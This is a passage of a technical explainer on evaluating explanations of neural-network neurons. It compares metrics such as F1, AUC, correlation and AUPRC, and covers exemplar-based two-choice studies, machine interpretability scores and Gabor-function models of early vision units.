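correlation = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − μ_a)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c).

The explanation "patterned surface" has a correlation of 0.70 with the neuron's activity. The square of the correlation, 0.49, is the share of the variation in activity that a straight-line prediction from the explanation accounts for.

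AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is useful when the concept vector has degrees. It puts the images in order of how well the explanation applies, calculates precision P and recall R at each possible cut-off k, and adds up

AUPRC = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ.

When images are scored only 0 or 1, "patterned surface" gets an AUPRC of 0.5. Suppose instead that raters' average judgement of how well the phrase fits is 0.9 for the lattices, 0.6 for the other ten images and 0 for the rest. AUPRC rises to 1 because every lattice ranks above every other image, and the correlation rises to 0.83. F1 stays at 0.67 because 0.9 and 0.6 both round to 1.

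### An explanation that is too narrow

Suppose that five of the ten lattices are wire mesh, while the others are on fabric or paper. The explanation "wire mesh" applies only to those five images, so it never wrongly predicts activity but misses half of the active images. The table compares it with "patterned surface", using ones and zeros for both vectors.

| Metric | "Patterned surface" (too broad) | "Wire mesh" (too narrow) |
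|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.5 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| AUC | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.75 | 0.997 |
| MAD | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| AUPRC | 0.5 | 0.505 |

Precision, inverse AUC and MAD do not reveal the missing lattices, and recall and AUC do not reveal the false positives. Accuracy reveals neither error because the vectors agree on nearly a thousand inactive images.

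The remaining metrics give both explanations clearly imperfect scores because they depend on both precision and recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. For a rare pattern, correlation is close to their geometric mean, √(precision × recall), which is 0.71 for both explanations. Neither mean can be high if precision or recall is low.

### Damaging a correct explanation on purpose

Oikarinen and colleagues used these two kinds of error to test the metrics. Each test starts with the correct concept vector for a neuron and randomly changes some of its labels. In the Missing Labels test, every 1 has a 50% chance of becoming a 0. In the Extra Labels test, randomly chosen 0s become 1s, doubling the number of 1s on average. For the lattice neuron, "wire mesh" corresponds to a typical result of removing labels, and "patterned surface" to a typical result of adding them.

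A useful metric should give the damaged vector c′ a lower score than the correct vector c. The researchers rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and calculated

Δs = s(a, c′) − s(a, c).

They then counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passes if this happens in over 90% of cases in each test, for both real and ideal neurons.

The real neurons came from eight settings, including image classifiers trained on objects, scenes and birds, and two versions of the language model GPT-2. The researchers simulated ideal neurons, whose activations match a concept exactly, at five frequencies, from active on about half of all inputs to one in 10,000. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each metric's score fell.

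| Metric | Missing Labels: real | Missing Labels: ideal | Extra Labels: real | Extra Labels: ideal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7 | 0 | 99.8 | 100 | Fails |
| F1 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | Passes |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 60.0 | 70.4 | 69.7 | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 100 | 53.7 | 60.0 | Fails |
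| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2 | 60.0 | 99.5 | 100 | Fails |
| AUC | 95.0 | 100 | 59.2 | 60.0 | Fails |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8 | 60.0 | 100 | 100 | Fails |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | Passes |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8 | 100 | 60.3 | 43.6 | Fails |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1 | 67.2 | 49.2 | 44.1 | Fails |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0 | 100 | 59.8 | 19.7 | Fails |
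| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | Passes |
| WPMI | 95.9 | 100 | 58.8 | 100 | Unclear |
| MAD | 59.8 | 60.0 | 99.3 | 100 | Fails |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | Passes |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2 | 100 | 95.6 | 89.5 | Unclear |

Spearman correlation compares the order of the images instead of their values, so it depends mostly on the order of the many inactive ones. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the means. WPMI, like MILAN's formula, adds up how well an explanation fits the active images and subtracts a penalty if it fits images in general, so its results depend on the size of that penalty. "Top-and-random" means half of the sample comes from the most activating inputs.

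Errors in real explanations are rarely random, and an overly broad explanation usually names a related category. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier, using real broader and narrower categories. The results changed more for some metrics than for others. AUC, for example, gave the broader category a lower score for 52% of neurons, up from 17% with random extra labels but still far below the required 90%. All five metrics that had passed before passed again.

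Every correct explanation in these tests was a named concept, such as an object category or a bird's wing colour, so the results for real neurons don't show how the metrics handle nameless patterns. The results for ideal neurons do apply to nameless patterns, because they depend only on the formulas and the neuron's frequency. For neurons in hidden layers, the researchers treated the object or scene category with the highest IoU as correct, which may have slightly favoured IoU.

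### Rare patterns and broad words

Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to rare concepts. If γ is the share of images on which an ideal neuron is active, doubling the number of ones lowers balanced accuracy by

γ / (2(1 − γ)).

AUC falls by the same amount when both vectors contain only ones and zeros. The drop is 0.056 if the neuron is active on 10% of images, 0.005 at 1% and 0.0005 at 0.1%. AUC therefore still passes for the lattice neuron, which is active on 1% of images, but fails for a neuron active on 0.1%. F1 falls by a third and IoU by half at every frequency.

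Real neurons show the same effect. In the bird dataset, every concept appears in at least 5% of the images, and AUC passed both tests on neurons that had learned these concepts. Each ImageNet class makes up only 0.1% of the images, and on the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, AUC detected the extra labels for just 30% of neurons.

Neurons that respond to patterns without names are likely to activate rarely and to have descriptions that are too broad. A particular weave may appear in very few photographs, while the words available to describe it also apply to many others. The imaginary stripe neuron, for example, activates on about two of the 120 striped images in the Describable Textures Dataset, which has 5,640 images in total (120 for each of 47 words). If the neuron activates on nothing else in the dataset, the explanation "striped" has a recall of 1 and an AUC of 0.99, but a correlation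 of 0.13 and an F1 of 0.03. Recall and AUC alone would make "striped" look like an excellent explanation.

Descriptions can be too broad even when suitable words exist. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check on text features. Language models turned each description into an exact search pattern. About half of the descriptions predicted their feature almost perfectly, and the rest had high recall but lower precision, to varying degrees. For example, a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello" may get a description that mentions only "Tom".

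### Ranking explanations of neurons with known concepts

Each of the two tests checks whether a metric detects one kind of damage. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether metrics can identify the correct explanation from a list. They used neurons whose concept is known, mostly in the final layers of classifiers, and scored every neuron with every explanation on the list. A good metric should rank the correct pairs above all the incorrect ones. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing.

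The table shows the average over ten settings and the results for two of them. Both use the same ImageNet classifier with correct image labels. In the last column, the researchers added 400 broader categories to the 1,000 classes, along with artificial neurons for those categories.

| Metric | Average of ten settings | ImageNet classes only | Classes and broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
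| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| MAD | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

When the list contains only the classes, even recall is almost perfect, because no explanation is a broader version of another. Adding broader words such as "dog" to a list of individual breeds lowers recall to 0.08, but correlation only to 0.94. A test on class names alone would miss recall's main weakness, which matters most for neurons whose only available descriptions are too broad.

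The averages separate the metrics less clearly. Precision fails the Missing Labels test, yet it scores almost as high as F1. Correlation does better than F1 in every setting, probably because F1 requires turning activations into ones and zeros, which discards information, and no single threshold suits all neurons. Correlation's advantage is less certain for hidden layers, whose neurons may differ from those with known concepts.

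### Finding the few images that matter

Recall is popular partly because it is cheap to measure, since raters need to judge only the images that activate the neuron. Correlation and F1 also require judgements about images that don't activate it. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that having three people label ImageNet's whole validation set for a single neuron and explanation would cost about $600.

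Labelling a random sample takes less work, but a sample of 100 from the lattice neuron's 1,000 images has a 35% chance of containing no lattice. Some studies therefore use top-and-random samples, which for the lattice neuron might consist of the ten active images and ten random ones. About nine times in ten, such a sample would include none of the ten false positives, and "patterned surface" would look like a perfect explanation. This is why correlation fails the Extra Labels test when researchers calculate it from top-and-random samples.

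The crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues avoids this problem with importance sampling, which chooses informative images more often and gives each chosen image a weight of p/q, where p is its probability under uniform sampling and q is its actual probability. An image that is 50 times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling counts one-fiftieth as much. To decide which images are informative, the researchers take the neuron's activation and a quick estimate of the concept vector from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, centre both on their means, and multiply them. This reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy about thirtyfold.

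The weights correct for how the images were chosen even if SigLIP's estimates are poor, but the savings will probably be smaller for a texture that SigLIP doesn't recognise. Choosing images by activation alone also worked better than uniform sampling, but it tends to miss images that fit the description without activating the neuron. Those images matter most when a description is too broad.

The researchers used this method to evaluate five ways of explaining neurons, on 100 neurons from a late layer in each of two ImageNet classifiers. Average correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Linear Explanations, a method that fits a neuron's activations across their whole range, did best. Rater errors lower these figures somewhat, but most explanations still predict far less of their neurons' activity than "patterned surface" does for the lattice neuron.

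Even with perfect labels, a rare pattern leaves few images from which to estimate a score. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a score on a probing dataset can be from its value on an unlimited supply of similar images. For precision, the error is at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

with probability 1 − δ, where m is the number of images to which the explanation applies. (Their names for precision and recall are the other way round.) "Patterned surface" applies to 20 images, so with 95% probability its measured precision of 0.5 is within 0.30 of the true value. Reducing this to 0.1 would take about 184 such images, or a dataset of 9,200 if patterned surfaces remain equally common.

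Choosing the best of many explanations requires more images, because a wrong one can win by luck. With 1,000 candidates, giving all of them the same guarantee takes nearly three times as many images as giving it to one. By contrast, accuracy can be measured precisely, with an error of at most 0.04 on the original 1,000 images, but it is almost useless because it gives "patterned surface" nearly the same score as a perfect explanation.

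### Good metrics can still mislead

Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable. Cosine similarity passes, for example, but it changes when a constant is added to all of a neuron's activations. Such a constant is unrelated to what the neuron detects, since the next layer can cancel it out. If the lattice neuron's activation were 2 on lattices and 1 on everything else, the correct explanation would have a cosine similarity of 0.20, while "image" would have 0.995. Adding a constant does not change correlation. In a test on a network with named bird attributes, adding 1 to every activation lowered cosine similarity's score for ranking explanations from 0.90 to 0.04.

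Two metrics that pass can also rank explanations differently. Suppose the lattice neuron activates at half strength on the other ten patterned surfaces. If the top 1% of activations count as active, "fine lattice" has an F1 of 1 and "patterned surface" has 0.67. But "patterned surface" has the higher correlation, 0.95 against 0.89, because the neuron also responds to those ten surfaces. Both results are reasonable, since F1 describes what activates the neuron strongly and correlation describes its whole range of activity. The difference is likely to matter for textures, which vary continuously and may activate a neuron to many different degrees.

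A score for one neuron also doesn't show whether the explanation fits other neurons equally well. If a second neuron were active only on the other ten patterned surfaces, "patterned surface" would have a correlation of 0.70 with each neuron, even though the two neurons are never active on the same image. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* reports that 82.1% of the language-model features it analysed share their description with at least one other feature. It proposes an additional score for how well a description distinguishes one feature from others.

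### Metrics in two labelling papers from 2026

Researchers still often use metrics that fail. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) try to avoid labels that are too broad. They compare the images that activate a neuron most with similar images that barely activate it, and look for a label that fits only the first group. This let them label a neuron "spider web" when other methods chose "spider".

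Three metrics measure how well a label matches the neuron's behaviour. The first, Diffusion Mean Activation, is the neuron's average activation on images generated from the label, divided by its highest activation on the probing dataset. The second is the inverse AUC between generated images and random photographs. The third is the correlation between the neuron's activations and SigLIP's scores for how well the label fits each photograph.

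Only the correlation passes both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. Inverse AUC fails the Missing Labels test, and mean activation has the same weakness as MAD. If every generated picture of wire mesh fully activates the lattice neuron, "wire mesh" gets a perfect mean activation even though that explanation misses half of the lattices.

The choice of metric affects which method looks best. The table shows averages over four networks, using candidate labels drawn partly from the contrasting images.

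| Method | Mean activation (%) | Inverse AUC | Correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 45.0 | 0.90 | 25.7 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 42.5 | 0.88 | 25.1 |
| Linear Explanations | 40.1 | 0.88 | 28.3 |

The new method leads on the two metrics that favour narrow labels, while Linear Explanations leads on correlation. Bouanani and colleagues point out that Linear Explanations has an advantage on correlation because it also learns from soft labels across the whole range of activations. But Linear Explanations also came first in the crowdsourcing study, where people judged the images, so its lead over CLIP-Dissect doesn't depend only on using SigLIP as the judge.

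Medical images of skin are closer to textures than most photographs are. Bouanani and colleagues had no suitable image generator for them and reported only correlation. The standard form of the new method scored 21.6%, slightly below CLIP-Dissect's 22.9%, while a version that subtracts less of what the contrasting images share scored 25.3%. The test used only 64 neurons and the standard errors were above 2 points, so these results don't establish which method is better.

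*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* uses generated images for neurons in the second-to-last layer. Its Activation Rate is the share of images generated from a description that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the images in the probing dataset do. This rate measures precision, so it also fails the Missing Labels test. The method reaches 86.3% on a ResNet-50 network, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect.

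Almost half of this lead comes from removing weak descriptions before calculating the final average. The method discards every description whose Activation Rate is below the initial average, then averages the rest. Removing below-average values always raises an average. Without this step, the method scored 72.9%. Discarding bad descriptions can be useful, but the final average then covers only the descriptions that were kept.

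Precision and inverse AUC suit generated images, whose labels are incomplete, because missing labels hardly affect either metric. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring recall separately, by asking people whether the description fits the photographs that activate the neuron, and combining it with precision into F1. For "wire mesh", a precision of 1 on generated images and a recall of 0.5 on photographs would give an F1 of 0.67.

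## Can example images serve as the explanation?

A metric such as correlation needs a concept vector, but the vector doesn't have to come from a phrase. Suppose someone picks nine photographs that strongly activate a neuron and offers them, without comment, as the explanation. Such photographs are called exemplars. They amount to a prediction that new images will activate the neuron if they resemble the exemplars and won't if they don't. Writing s(x, E) for the similarity between an image x and the set of exemplars E, the concept vector is

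c = (s(x₁, E), s(x₂, E), …, s(xₙ, E)).

People can judge the similarity, or a model can calculate it. Researchers have mostly shown people two new images and asked which one belongs with the exemplars, which is easier than filling in a whole concept vector.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) gave ten people this task for channels of InceptionV1. One of the two new photographs was among those that activate the channel most, and the other was among those that activate it least. Beside them, participants saw nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating reference images. They chose correctly 92% of the time when the references were photographs, and 82% of the time when the references were synthetic images generated to push the channel's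 activation as high or as low as possible. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Performance was high in most layers, including lower ones where the images show stripes, colours and textures. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. The number of reference images mattered more. People answered correctly 73% of the time with a single strongly activating photograph, and 91% of the time with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. This makes sense because one photograph of a woven basket could illustrate the weave, the colour, the basket or the table under it, and more photographs rule out some of these.

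Borowski and colleagues also looked at the channels that people found difficult. Some had very diverse reference images, and others seemed to respond to something that matches no human concept. The researchers were often surprised when participants found the right image, and couldn't tell how they had done it. Participants may have recognised a pattern they couldn't describe, or they may have found the answer another way.

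### Nine networks and 767 units

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the same task on a much larger scale. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. The researchers tested 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. About 30 people answered for each unit.

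They picked a layer at random before picking a unit within it, so the early and middle layers, which neither Laina and colleagues nor Colin and colleagues tested, are well represented.

With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. The differences between networks were small and mostly not statistically significant. People scored slightly lower on the two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet. Scores varied far more between units within a network, but part of that variation is noise, because with 30 answers per unit, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

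Synthetic references were less helpful than photographs in all seven networks for which the researchers generated them. (They left out the two transformers because they had no generation method they trusted.) Among the ResNet-50 variants, synthetic references worked best for one trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. In ordinary networks, changing pixels to raise an activation easily produces noise-like patterns that mean nothing to people, and this training makes that less likely. Even for this variant, photographs were much more helpful.

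People did about equally well on early and late layers in most of the networks, but clearly better on later layers in the two trained on captions. So there is no general sign that exemplars stop working in the layers where textures and other graphical patterns are common. This is encouraging for patterns without names, though a layer's average could hide individual units that nobody understood.

### Less extreme images

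The 80% accuracy is for choosing between the images that activate a unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with less extreme images for two networks, ResNet-50 and its caption-trained counterpart. They took the strongly activating image from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations and made the weakly activating image correspondingly less extreme. They kept the same reference images.

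Accuracy fell sharply at the first step, from the extremes to the 99th percentile, and further after that. With synthetic references, it was already close to chance at the 99th percentile, and the researchers didn't test these references on anything harder. Units that people had found easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy.

A photograph at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations has over ten thousand others above it, because ImageNet's training set contains more than a million. The references came from the 180 or so photographs that activate the unit most. Under several of the metrics described earlier, which count the top 1% of activations as active, a photograph at the 99th percentile is only just active. Exemplars from the very top therefore seem to be a poor guide to most of the images that activate a unit.

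One possible reason is that the unit responds to something different at moderate activations. Zimmermann and colleagues consider this unlikely because the activations form a single smooth distribution without a separate peak at the top. But two patterns that activate the unit to overlapping degrees could also produce a smooth distribution. A simpler possibility is that the pattern is still there but smaller, fainter or in the background, so people are less likely to notice it.

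### Answering by elimination

Another weakness, present even in the easy version of the task, is that participants can sometimes find the answer by elimination. They see weakly activating references as well as strongly activating ones, so they may notice that one of the new photographs belongs with the weak group. If all the weakly activating references show corn and one of the two new photographs shows corn, participants can correctly choose the other without knowing what the unit detects.

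Colin and colleagues tested how much this matters in a control experiment before their study of clicking and describing. In the two-choice task for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, they replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the exact middle of each unit's ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. Such images give almost no information about what activates the unit. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% of 1,840 trials for ViT-B/32, both significantly above the 50% expected from guessing.

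The table compares these baselines with the original scores, which Colin and colleagues take from the nine-network study.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with strongly activating references | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26 points |
| Share of trials solved by recognising the pattern (estimate) | about 57% | about 57% |

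ResNet-50 has the highest raw accuracy, but ViT-B/32 leads once the baselines are subtracted. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from this task can't be used to compare networks. Subtracting a baseline also fits how Barez and colleagues define an explanation's utility in their survey, as people's rate of correct predictions with the explanation minus their rate without it.

Subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction, though. Suppose that participants recognise the pattern in a share k of the trials and fall back on elimination in the rest, where they succeed with the baseline probability b. Their accuracy is then

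A = k + (1 − k)b, which gives k = (A − b)/(1 − b).

This last row of the table puts the two networks level. The reversal is also uncertain because sampling error in the two baselines alone is about three points, roughly the size of ViT-B/32's lead. The control therefore shows that ResNet-50's higher score was not evidence of better interpretability, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable.

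Choosing by elimination is partly legitimate, because what fails to activate a unit is part of its behaviour, and an explanation may well include examples of it. But someone who rules out a photograph because it shows corn has learned nothing about the pattern that does activate the unit, and will have no basis for choosing when neither photograph shows corn.

### Using a similarity model instead of people

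Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. A model that measures how similar two images look could replace those responses at almost no cost, provided that its results match people's.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tried this with LPIPS, a measure that runs both images through an image classifier and compares their activations at several layers. For each new image, they took its similarity to the closest of the nine exemplars,

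s(x, E) = max over e in E of sim(x, e),

and had the program choose the image with the higher value. They then compared its choices with those people had made for ResNet-50 in the nine-network study. The agreement was best in the two earlier of the four groups of layers they examined, with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. In the later groups it was weaker.

LPIPS is thus most useful where patterns without names are likely to be common, though even there it is only a rough substitute for human judgment. The decline in later layers is unsurprising, because people immediately group two photographs of dogs in different poses, even though the photographs share little of the visual detail that LPIPS measures.

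Klindt and colleagues then used LPIPS to build a simpler score, the average similarity between a unit's five most activating images. They preferred it because the program's accuracy on the two-choice task was often close to 100% and so didn't separate the units well. But the simpler score only measures whether those five images look alike, without using any new images, and they can look alike because of something that doesn't affect the unit's activation.

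Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, kept the two-choice task and improved the similarity measure. Their Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim, which combines several modern vision models and has been tuned to match people's judgements of which images look alike. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each new image q, average its DreamSim similarity to the nine strongly activating exemplars E⁺, and do the same for the nine weakly activating ones E⁻.
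2. Subtract the second average from the first: Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).
3. Turn the difference between the strongly activating image q⁺ and the weakly activating image q⁻ into a probability of choosing correctly: p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).
4. Average p over 20 such pairs of images.

The constant α sets how quickly p approaches 0 or 1. The researchers fitted it, the only part of the score that needed fitting, on 5% of the units that people had judged. For example, if a lattice photograph has Δ = 0.3, a beach photograph has Δ = −0.1 and α is 5, then p = σ(2), or 0.88.

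The table shows how strongly the score correlates with human accuracy when the score is based on DreamSim or either of two older similarity measures. The last column compares network averages, with a separate average for each version of the task.

| Similarity measure | Correlation across units | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DreamSim | 0.80 | 0.98 |

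DreamSim's correlation of 0.80 is about as high as the data allow. The researchers estimate that, with only 30 answers per unit, noise in the human scores would limit even an excellent measure to about 0.82. The correlations across networks are higher but less informative. LPIPS reaches 0.98 there even though it is a poor guide to individual units, so a high correlation across networks doesn't show that a measure matches human perception.

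Zimmermann and colleagues also made predictions in advance. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and 236 people then did the two-choice task for these units. The predicted average accuracy was 0.99 for the high-scoring units and about 0.6 for the low-scoring ones, and people came close to both. The correlation across these units was 0.85, partly because they came from the two ends of the range.

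Because scoring no longer required people, the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.54). Within networks, scores started high, dipped in the first fifth of the layers, and then rose until shortly before the end. An exploratory comparison of one layer's units with the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder found no systematic difference.

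A high score doesn't mean that a unit has learned anything. An untrained network scored well above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour, which is easy to match. The score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then declined as the network learned more complex features.

The machine score also has the problem that Colin and colleagues found. A weakly activating image that resembles the weak exemplars lowers Δ(q⁻) and so raises p, which means the score can rise by elimination. Close agreement with people's answers can't reveal this, because people were using the same shortcut. As a remedy, replacing E⁺ with mid-ranked images and recalculating the score would give a baseline for every unit in all 835 networks without recruiting anyone.

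### From two choices to a correlation

Oikarinen and colleagues classify the metric in the nine-network study as approximately AUC. Like AUC, each trial compares an image that activates the neuron with one that does not, but it uses only images from the extremes of the neuron's activation range. An interpretation that is too broad can therefore still score well, as it can under AUC.

The lattice neuron from the previous section is active on ten images out of a thousand. Someone who looks at nine lattices and concludes that the neuron responds to patterned surfaces will do very well on the two-choice task. If 99 of the 990 inactive images also show patterned surfaces, this explanation has an AUC of 0.95, but its correlation with the neuron's activity is only 0.29. The task takes its inactive images from the bottom of the ranking, where patterned surfaces may be rarer still, so accuracy could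 be even higher than 95%.

Using less extreme images doesn't solve this. It makes the active image harder to recognise, but the inactive image still comes from the lower part of the ranking rather than from the images that most resemble the exemplars without activating the neuron.

A better test fills in the concept vector for a random sample of images. Nobody has to change the explanation for this, only the way of scoring it:

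1. Set the exemplars aside, along with any near-duplicates, so that they don't count as new images.
2. Draw a random sample of other images and record the neuron's activation on each.
3. Calculate each image's similarity to the exemplars, or have several people rate it and take the average.
4. Correlate the similarities with the activations.

The table applies this to the lattice neuron, with invented similarities and ten other patterned surfaces in the sample.

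| Images | Number | Activation | Similarity to the exemplars | Similarity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine lattices | 10 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Other patterned surfaces | 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Everything else | 980 | 0 | spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 |

Every lattice is more similar to the exemplars than any other image, so accuracy on the two-choice task would be 100%, but the correlation between similarity and activation is only 0.52. Much of the shortfall comes from the 980 ordinary images. The neuron responds to none of them, yet their similarity to the exemplars varies. For example, a beach may look slightly more like a lattice than a face does.

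The last column counts only similarity above 0.5, which removes this variation and raises the correlation to 0.89. The remaining error is real because the exemplars still predict some activity for the other patterned surfaces. If the similarity model couldn't distinguish the two kinds of surface, the exemplars would do no better than the phrase "patterned surface".

One can fit the cut-off of 0.5, or a smoother curve from similarity to activation, on images outside the sample. Fitting either on the sample itself would make the exemplars look better than they are. A comparison with text explanations should do the same fitting for the text, because a model's estimate of how well "fine lattice" matches each image also needs a cut-off. AUPRC needs no cut-off because it depends only on the order of the images, and here it would be 1.

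The similarity model must also be independent of the neuron. If it measured similarity using activations from the neuron's own layer, the neuron would contribute to both vectors, and the correlation would partly compare the neuron with itself. A further check is to repeat the calculation with other neurons' exemplars. If they predict the lattice neuron's activity almost as well, its own exemplars explain little that is specific to it.

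Having people rate each of 1,000 images three times would take 3,000 answers per unit, a hundred times as many as the nine-network study collected. Importance sampling, which Oikarinen and colleagues used to reduce the work of judging text explanations, should help here too, and DreamSim could quickly estimate which images are worth rating. Rating images one at a time also prevents people from reaching an answer by ruling out a second image.

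### Explanation or display?

One objection is that nine photographs explain nothing. They are a sample of the neuron's behaviour, and they can't be false in the way that the label "dog heads" can, because the neuron does respond to them. The viewer has to work out from them how the neuron will respond to other images. When people fail the two-choice task, we can't tell whether the neuron is incoherent, the exemplars were badly chosen or the viewers looked at the wrong thing. This may be why researchers usually treat the results as a measure of the neuron's "interpretability" and not of an explanation's accuracy.

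But text explanations also depend on the reader, who has to decide which images count as "striped". If an explanation is whatever helps a person predict which images activate a neuron, exemplars qualify to the extent that they help with this, and they clearly help for the strongest and weakest images. They also keep details that words tend to lose, such as the exact spacing of lines, as Lad and colleagues' comparison of photographs with paragraphs suggests. For a texture with no name, exemplars may be the only explanation a person can use straight away.

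The more serious objection is that exemplars don't show which of their shared properties the unit responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its exemplars would nearly all show birds, so a viewer can't tell whether it responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky. Feathers and birds usually appear together, so confusing them hardly matters on most photographs, and an evaluation on ordinary photographs will rarely expose the mistake.

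In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a test for this problem. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, one with a square patch placed where it lowered the activation most and the other with the patch placed where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knew that the unit responds to feathers, for example, would choose the copy in which the feathers were still visible.

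Without references, people were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they assumed that covering the main object lowers the neuron's activation most. With nine strongly activating photographs as references, accuracy rose only to 66–67%. Synthetic images, which are supposed to isolate the property that matters, gave about the same accuracy, as did a mixture of the two. With the same correction as before, the references helped people recognise what mattered in roughly one trial in six.

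This is much weaker than the results for choosing between whole photographs, but the test's design may partly explain why. In one condition, the researchers blurred everything in each reference photograph except the most important patch, which nearly gives away the answer, yet accuracy did not improve. The two experts who took the test had helped design it, but they scored in the same range as everyone else. Some trials may therefore be nearly impossible for anybody. A plain square also adds four new edges to the image, and a unit that responds to lines or textures might react to those.

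Even so, the two kinds of test together suggest that people can often use exemplars to pick out images that activate a neuron strongly without knowing which feature of those images causes the activation. This may be good enough for predicting activity on ordinary photographs. It will fail on images that separate features which usually occur together, such as a feather boa or a plucked chicken. Adding those two photographs to the exemplars, each labelled with the neuron's activation, would show whether the neuron responds to feathers or to the bird's body, which nine more photographs of birds would not.

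## Can a formula or a family of synthetic images serve as the explanation?

Photographs of birds nearly always show feathers and a bird's shape together, but a feather boa or a plucked chicken shows one without the other. An experimenter who draws the test images from scratch can isolate any property and vary it in steps as small as necessary. Neuroscientists have long studied the visual cortex this way. They show an animal a simple pattern, vary one property such as its angle, and plot the neuron's response as a tuning curve. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* recommends tuning curves for artificial networks too. If a formula reproduces the curve, it can serve as a numerical explanation in place of a verbal one.

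### The Gabor function

The best-known formula of this kind is the Gabor function, which describes neurons in area V1 of the visual cortex. It takes the simple striped pattern from earlier and fades it out with distance from a centre:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ),

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ. The cosine makes the stripes and the exponential makes them fade.

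As before, θ is the orientation of the stripes, λ their spacing and φ their phase. The two new parameters are σ, the width of the patch in which the stripes are visible, and γ, which stretches or shortens the patch along the stripes.

The predicted response to an image I is

r = max(0, Σ g(x, y) · I(x, y)).

A convolutional filter followed by ReLU performs the same steps. The first layers of vision networks learn Gabor filters at many orientations and scales, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*.

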